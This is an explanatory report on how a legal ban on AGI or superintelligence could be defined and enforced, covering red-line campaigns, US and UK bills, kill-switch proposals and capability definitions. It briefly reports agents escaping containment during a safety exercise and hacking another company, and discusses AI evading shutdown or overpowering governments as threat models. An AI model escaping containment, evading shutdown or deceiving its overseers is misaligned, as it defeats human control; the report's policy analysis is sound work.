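# Legal Red Lines on AGI Research: How a Ban Could Be Defined and Enforced

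## What a red line on AGI research is

A red line on AGI research is a legal ban on work that leads to artificial intelligence at least as capable as humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. An open letter in March 2023 brought the demand for a limit to a wide audience, and by autumn 2026 legislators had put forward bills against superintelligence in Britain and the United States.

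### AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions of superintelligence differ. A press release from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The preamble to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets the threshold at "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every living mathematician, programmer and lawyer but could not manage a long negotiation might meet the first definition but not the second. Senator Bernie Sanders added a condition about control when he announced his US bill in September 2026, describing a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", according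 to Axios in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

Public debate is often about AGI, but most drafted bans name superintelligence. Timing probably explains much of this difference. On the day Sanders made his announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A ban on AGI would have immediately started a dispute over whether a product already on the market was illegal, and nobody has a test that could settle it. A ban on superintelligence would target a more distant technology and leave existing products available. It would also be easier to build a coalition around, since many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence also say they want AI tools for medicine and science.

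A law that sets its threshold at superintelligence may apply only after a developer has already built AGI. People also use "AGI" and "superintelligence" more loosely in everyday language than in drafted text. For example, Jon Wolfsthal, a signatory with a background at the US National Security Council, wrote his supporting comment on the Statement entirely about AGI.

### Red lines, pauses, licences and promises

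A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, describes red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One of its examples is giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which would be unlawful regardless of any fee, safety certificate or good purpose.

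A moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The *Section by Section* summary of the proposed US Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act describes one that would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly lifted the halt.

Under a licensing system, the activity is unlawful unless officially permitted. The data-centre moratorium's drafters want the later, comprehensive law to work partly this way, with the government reviewing and approving AI products before release.

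A duty of care requires people to take reasonable care in what they do, but it does not prohibit any activity in advance. For example, a carmaker may sell cars without asking anyone whether each design is worth the risk, but it must compensate a driver who is injured because it was careless with the brakes.

Companies have also set thresholds for themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company is to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote this threshold, decides when a model has reached it, and can change it, so it only resembles a red line. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, leading developers pledged to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that a true red line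 does not allow.

Actual proposals mix these forms. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence together with an immediate pause on advanced AI. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the word "prohibition" but sets conditions for lifting it, which makes it a moratorium by the definition above. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said in a comment that Hardin reproduces, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, the Statement is closer to a licence, since a developer who could show that a system was safe might go ahead. The text only partly supports this reading, because one of its two conditions is public support, which a developer cannot meet with a safety test.

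### The six parts of a prohibition

Anyone drafting a legal prohibition has to decide six things. This hypothetical clause covers all six: "A person who knowingly develops a superintelligent AI system in this country, except in safety research under a minister's written approval, commits an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison."

- The banned object is the superintelligent system. Drafters may describe it by what it can do, by the computing power that went into it, or by particular skills and lines of work that lead towards it.
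- The banned act is developing it. Owning, publishing, selling or running such a system would each need a word of its own.
- The mental element is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor has to prove, here "knowingly".
- The exemptions cover approved safety research in this clause. Military work is another obvious candidate, and a broad enough exemption can swallow the rule.
- The penalty is prison. It could as well be a fine, the loss of a licence or an order to delete the model.
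- The territorial reach is "in this country", so the same company could do the same work on rented machines abroad.

The mental element is unusually hard to define for AI. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that not even the creators of large models could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. If so, a laboratory might train a superintelligent system without realizing it, and a ban on doing so "knowingly" would not cover it. Adding "recklessly" would cover a laboratory that saw the risk and went ahead without good reason.

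National legislators control a red line's territorial reach less than any other part of it. The US data-centre moratorium would use trade to try to extend its reach. According to the *Section by Section* summary, it would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable protections.

### Research, development, deployment and use

The phrase "AGI research" covers several activities that a statute has to distinguish. Research is finding things out through theory or experiment and publishing the results. Development is building a particular system, mainly by training it. Deployment is putting the system into service or making it available to others, and use is what a person then does with it.

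The examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* fall at different points along this path. The nuclear rule concerns use. Another example would forbid deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and another would forbid developing systems that nobody can shut down at once if humans lose control of them. A further example would forbid both developing and deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. None of the examples bans research as such. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise concerns development, and the 2023 letter concerns training.

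People disagree about how early a ban should apply. A ban on research would cover much harmless work, since a better training method may be as useful for a translation program as for a superintelligence. A ban that starts at deployment can come too late. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders cited the episode, Axios reported. A ban on deployment alone would not have covered it, because it happened during the developer's own testing.

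Red lines can also be divided into those on what people do with AI and those on what AI systems do on their own. The World Economic Forum (2025) includes both, and its examples of the second kind include unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. A rule against misuse can bind the user, but because a court cannot punish a model, a rule against a model's behaviour has to bind someone further up the supply chain, usually the developer.

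### Four public statements

The letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause covering all key actors, during which laboratories and outside experts would agree on shared safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 people who had signed when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May and later more than 31,000. The letter lacked the detail a law would need, because it gave no measure of "more powerful". Developers went on to train much stronger models.

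A year later a smaller group tried to be more exact about the danger. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The participants set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- no AI system should be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people have expressly approved the step and taken part in it;
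- none should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- none should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously;
- none should be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the text, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and some British government officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that they also met senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm for the text.

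The Beijing signatories asked for international institutions "to govern AGI development safely and inclusively", and for national registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but not for a ban on AGI. They also wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. That requirement suits a licensing scheme, where the applicant has to satisfy the regulator, but fits poorly with a criminal offence, which the prosecution normally has to prove.

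The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, as the UN General Assembly's session opened. It has since gathered more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations. The signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and people in the industry such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign, but it also means a signature does not show support for a ban on superintelligence.

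The Statement on Superintelligence is the only one of the four to demand such a ban by name. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, the same date as Bloomberg's article *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. The institute has published two counts of the statement's signatures, 71,390 on the statement's own page and 134,015 on its page for the 2023 letter, so the total is uncertain.

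The institute released the Statement with a US poll in which 64% said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who support the present unregulated development, but not supporting unregulated development is different from opposing a race. The Statement includes an object, an act and conditions for ending the ban, but no mental element, exemptions, penalty or territorial reach. It also doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists agree or the public has consented.

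### The deadline of end-2026

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for, and no negotiation under way could produce it by the end of the month. The organisers had suggested that states endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance define a clear set in July, and that a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement open the way to treaty talks by December. Their record of progress lists a workshop at the Indian summit but no endorsement by states. In Geneva in July, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for worldwide controls, but the next Dialogue is in May 2027, as reported in dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

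Governments issued several declarations in the autumn, including *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September and the President of the Republic of Finland published. The Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that 22 political leaders backed it at the start, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. Its backers want mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, but did not say what those thresholds should be.

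Six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Developers promised independent evaluation and mechanisms for shutting their systems down (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the declaration set no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, one of the two organisations behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

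On 21 November, states at UN-backed talks in Geneva extended their discussions of lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's more familiar examples of a red line, to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Decisions there require consensus, so any one country can block them, as CNA explained in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The organisers of the Global Call had argued that red lines were feasible because they are the least that rival states can agree on. But governments disagree over which risks matter, particularly between richer and poorer countries, a divide Goldberg discussed with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

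Two days after the weapons talks, Guterres urged states at a summit in Barbados to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would mean late 2027. The framework would not be a treaty or a regulation either, according to remarks the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill made before the summit (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

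## The prohibitions proposed so far

Without an international agreement, a ban on superintelligence would have to come from national legislatures. The main proposals are before the US Congress and the British Parliament, and none had become law by early December 2026.

The proposed prohibitions differ in what they would stop. Two bills would ban superintelligence permanently, and the American one would also pause a much wider range of work. A conditional ban would keep a system off the market until its developer meets a requirement such as federal testing. Other proposals would restrict the data centres that AI needs, or let ministers switch off a dangerous system. One American draft would stop the states from making such rules.

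| Proposal | Kind | Sponsor and date | Main rule | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538), US | Permanent ban, with a pause and then charters | Sen. Bernie Sanders, 23 September 2026; Rep. Greg Casar, 24 September | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence; advanced AI development stops until a new department has staff and rules | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027 |
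| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, UK | Permanent ban | Alex Sobel MP, 8 September 2026 | Nobody may develop, deploy or operate superintelligence; government monitors and restricts precursors | Second reading set for 13 November; no government support |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), US | Conditional ban | Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, September 2025 | No deployment of an advanced system unless its developer takes part in federal evaluation | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
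| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), US | Ban on an input | Sen. Bernie Sanders, 25 March 2026 | No building or upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| "Kill switch" amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, UK | Emergency shutdown power | Alex Sobel MP, May 2026; later Lord Clement-Jones | A minister may shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk | Government rejected the idea |
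| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, US | Bar on state laws | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | States may not regulate model development | Discussion draft |

### The US bill: a ban, a pause and a charter

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September, before they had a text to publish. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called it "forthcoming". Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, their description had changed to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's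 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only matches human performance is AGI in the usual sense, so the earlier wording would probably have banned AGI as well.

The permanent ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It also covers some systems short of superintelligence that show what the sponsors call precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

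The pause would affect companies much sooner, because it would start at once and apply to advanced AI, which the bill defines by the amount of computation used in training. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune (adjust through further training) a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that they had not yet released. Products already on sale could apparently stay on the market. But without an exception for repairs, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a released model could not retrain the model to remove it.

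The pause has no end date. It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). Both conditions depend on politicians. Congress could withhold the department's funding, or the Senate could refuse to confirm its head, and the pause would continue without a vote to extend it. An administration that disliked the pause could instead fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules.

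After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as an American bank needs a charter before it can open.

1. The company obtains a charter.
2. Before it builds a system, it submits a pre-development plan to the department.
3. The department monitors the system throughout its life, inspects it before release and supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands.
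4. The company obtains final approval before it deploys the system to the public.
5. If the system later proves dangerous, the department can order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it. A company that breaks the law can lose its authorisation.

A company needs permission to be in the business, and each system needs separate approval. No charter could cover superintelligence. If someone built it anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

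The strictness of the charter system would depend mostly on rules that the department had yet to write, with advice from a scientific board. Officials can revise rules faster than Congress can amend a statute, which is an advantage because AI changes quickly. But two presidents could run very different systems under the same act. A president who wanted faster development could not legalise superintelligence, but the department could approve almost everything below it.

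The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

### Reception in the United States

Some employees of the laboratories the bill would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. He could hold this view without thinking disaster likely, if he considers the possible loss too great to gamble on. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, went further and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome"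 of the present course. These few endorsements do not establish how common support for a ban is among their colleagues.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" (ITIF (2026)). His argument applies more clearly to the pause than to the permanent ban. The pause would stop companies from improving systems that researchers and businesses already use, and the losses would grow with every month the department took to get ready. The permanent ban would give up only the extra benefits of superintelligence, which nobody can yet estimate. Casar replied to such criticism by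 saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs himself.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, took a position between the two. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

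Even supporters of a ban on superintelligence disagree about the pause. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, has shared a different draft with congressional offices in both parties. He explained in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the draft would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. He argues that slowing the approach to superintelligence does not remove the danger of reaching it. A narrower bill would also answer much of Castro's objection. However, it relies heavily on someone recognising a superintelligence, or a system close to becoming one, in time to stop it. A pause on all the largest models doesn't need such a fine judgement, but for the same reason it stops more harmless work.

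The companies' own proposals are further from a ban. OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Under that approach, superintelligence would become permissible once the techniques were good enough, whereas Sanders wants it to stay illegal.

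The Trump administration opposes the licensing part of the bill in principle. The Standard reported that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. The bill's charter, which involves approval before deployment, is mandatory licensing. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled in September. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House backer of the bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

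The bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders has said he will revive the legislation in the next one. Democratic committee chairs could then give it hearings and votes. Passing it would be much harder, since most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto.

### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The group was already campaigning in Parliament before the bill. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2026). The bill would instead have Britain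 ban superintelligence at home first and then press other countries to follow.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which it defines by the ability to damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. It would have the government monitor and restrict precursors, meaning resources or inputs that could materially contribute to building such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also commit Britain to working for an international prohibition. The bill's first stated purpose is the "effective prevention" of superintelligence development in the United Kingdom. The powers over precursors serve that purpose, since punishing a developer after it had succeeded might be too late.

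The British bill has no equivalent of the American pause. A company training a large model in California would have to stop on the day the US act took effect, while a company doing the same work in London could continue unless the government had restricted a precursor it was using. The British bill would therefore cost industry less at first, but it would leave ministers to decide which precursors to restrict and how severely.

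Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. Miotti calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would be beyond anyone's control, and so would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon that a country could own. If he is right, winning the race to build one would bring a country no military advantage, and each government would have a selfish reason to ban it, unless it expected to keep control of its own system.

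More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September in support of the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026). They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat" and asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

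The government said the bill was not the right approach, but it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Burnham has since accepted much of the campaigners' account of the danger. He told MPs on the Liaison Committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" where it could improve itself without human direction, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

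None of Burnham's guardrails prohibits building a particular kind of system. A developer could follow all of them while working towards superintelligence, provided it could show that people would stay in control. Sobel and ControlAI think nobody can show this with present methods, so they see no point in leaving the possibility open.

Without government support, the bill has little chance. Very few private members' bills become law, mainly because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Commons set the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays MPs usually have time for only the first few bills on the list, and a single objection stops any other bill from going through without a debate. Before that date, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers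 Play Catch Up* judged that the bill was unlikely to progress much further, and described such bills as a way to pressure the government. The bill has done better at that, bringing together cross-party supporters and making the government state its position.

### Evaluation before deployment

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is older than either ban. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials the department requested, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Nobody could deploy an advanced system commercially without meeting those duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day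 of a violation.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires developers to take part in the evaluation, but they could still release a model that performed alarmingly. The evaluation would give the government information about the most capable systems, which officials could use to decide whether a stricter law was necessary. The department would also have to suggest ways for Congress to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. Sanders and Casar's charter system goes further because their department could refuse approval.

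### Stopping the data centres

Sanders had already tried to slow AI development by restricting data centres, introducing the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. In the words of its official title, the halt would last "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). That legislation would have to set up federal safety reviews, protect workers and the environment, and require the consent of local communities, according to the legislative summary on congress.wiki.

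Those conditions and the sponsors' reasons both go well beyond superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* quotes, among its findings, a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A senator could vote for the moratorium because of unemployment or electricity prices without having an opinion on whether machines will escape human control.

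The bill has an important legal advantage, because nobody needs to define superintelligence to know whether a company is building a data centre. But it would hold back harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones. It would also leave existing data centres running, so a company that already had enough computing power could keep training larger models for some time.

Local voters have gone further than Congress. Landes reports that voters decided about 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. They were mostly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The results show that restrictions on data centres can win elections, but they are weak evidence of whether voters would support a ban on superintelligence.

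### The British kill switch

In May 2026, four months before he introduced his ban, Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers for cases where an AI system threatens lives, essential services or national security. The bill was the government's own, so it would get the parliamentary time that private members' bills lack. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

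Under the amendment, the Secretary of State could order operators to shut down an AI system or a whole data centre. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment in advance and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice of a shutdown as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, the operator would have to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before reopening a data centre.

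Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a version in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea.

A kill switch could help to enforce a ban, though it does not itself make any research unlawful. Miotti said that ministers could use it if they had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. But they might not find out until the system had copied itself to machines elsewhere. British ministers cannot switch off a data centre in another country, so Mondaq's commentators thought the measure would work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

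### A federal bar on state bans

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would bar states from regulating AI model development. American states can pass their own AI laws, so campaigners who fail in Congress could try state legislatures, but the draft would largely remove that option. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the named sponsors of the discussion draft, dated 2 June 2026. Its first title would set federal rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

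The bar would work through pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also reserve a subject for itself by saying so in a statute. If Congress reserved model development, a developer facing a state ban could ask a court to declare the ban unenforceable. The court would only have to decide whether the state was regulating development, not whether superintelligence was dangerous or whether the state had defined it well.

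A state superintelligence ban modelled on the Sanders or Sobel bill would almost certainly fail that test, because both bills prohibit development itself. State rules on how people use AI, such as a rule against letting a chatbot give medical advice, would be easier to defend, as would local decisions about where to build data centres. State safety duties for developers would be in more doubt, because a duty to test a model during training regulates development even if the state's aim is to protect the public after release.

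There are good reasons to have a single national rule, since a model trained in one state is sold in all of them and a developer could avoid a state ban by moving its training to another state. But pre-emption would block state bans even if Congress had not passed a ban of its own. If Congress passed the Obernolte and Trahan draft and left the Sanders bill in committee, no state could prohibit the development of superintelligence, and federal law would still allow it.

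## Defining the banned system by what it can do

A court cannot enforce a ban on superintelligence without a definition it can apply to a particular computer system. Legislators have tried two tests, one comparing the system with people and the other based on whether it could overpower a government or humanity as a whole. The US ban outlaws a system that meets either test, while the British bill uses only the second.

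| Text | Comparison with people | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary of 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| The same bill, press release of 23 September 2026 | Exceeds humans across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
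| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Superhuman across domains and able to operate alone for long periods | Could modify itself to get round human control |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, UK, draft of May 2026 | None | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |

### Better than people

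The American bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed its definition of a banned system in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary covered AGI, because it included systems that only match people. The wording of 23 September, which Common Dreams quoted, covers only systems that exceed people.

The change from "a broad range" of domains to "most" narrowed the ban further. If a court recognised twenty domains of human thought, it might accept eight as a broad range, but "most" would require at least eleven. Under the later wording, a system that beat people in a few domains and only equalled them in the rest would fall outside the permanent ban, though the pause and the charter rules could still apply to it.

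Neither version specifies whether the system has to beat the average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive. A program that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers exceeds human performance by the first standard but not the second. If the standard is the average adult, some products already on sale might count as superintelligent, at least in written work. Adding a phrase such as "the best human experts" would prevent this.

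Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing AI, S. 2938, has a more demanding definition. The website Congress Docket summarises its criteria as long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and the potential for self-modification that gets round human control. A highly capable system that only answered questions would lack the first of these. When Sanders announced his own bill, he described a mind that could operate beyond human control, and the definition in S. 2938 is closer to that description than the one in his bill.

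However, S. 2938's definition of "superintelligence" would not be used to imprison anyone. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses the term only when it instructs the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether the systems the department tests could reach that level. The bill restricts the deployment of "advanced" systems, which it defines by computing power. A loose term is easier for officials to use in a report than for a jury to apply.

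A U.S. law that left "superintelligence" undefined would now risk covering ordinary AI, such as spam filters. In September, Donald Trump said he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams.

### Power over governments

Clause 3 of ControlAI's May draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously harm national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities in their work. The authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system's abilities with those of humans. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.

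A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the system is adaptive, that it can overcome these authorities in one of the listed ways, and that it can seriously damage national security as a result. Nobody would need to measure its intelligence, so a machine that surpassed every doctor and lawyer but could not overcome these authorities would be lawful. This definition fits the campaigners' reason for wanting a ban, which is that people might lose control. It also uses expertise the state already has, since armed forces and intelligence services regularly test their own defences.

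The list of verbs is very broad, though. Circumventing the police is much easier than neutralising them, and a drug dealer can do it with an encrypted phone. Only the requirement of serious damage to national security excludes minor cases. The draft is also unclear about whether a system has to overcome all four authorities or just one. Parliament, the courts and the Bank of England are not among the listed authorities, so a system that could rig an election would count only if a court accepted that rigging an election subverts the government.

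The American definition sets a higher threshold. According to the Los Angeles Times, the system must be able to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary of 3 September gave overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as examples, but the press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, mentions only overthrowing it. The earlier wording could have covered a good deal of political software, because a program that produced very persuasive propaganda might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

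The remaining example is still odd, because many coups have removed a government and left humanity in charge of its affairs. Under the bill, an AI system that could overthrow the US government would be a superintelligence, but it is unclear whether one that could overthrow the French government would be.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it would be to compare a system with people in court. American courts generally let prosecutors use a company president's statements against the company, so Greg Brockman's remark about Astra and AGI, which Axios reported, could be evidence. But the remark would prove little without measurements, because it was tentative and AGI has no agreed test.

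The available measurements conflict. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for the model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Each score used a different harness, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out the moves it chooses. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model as it works.

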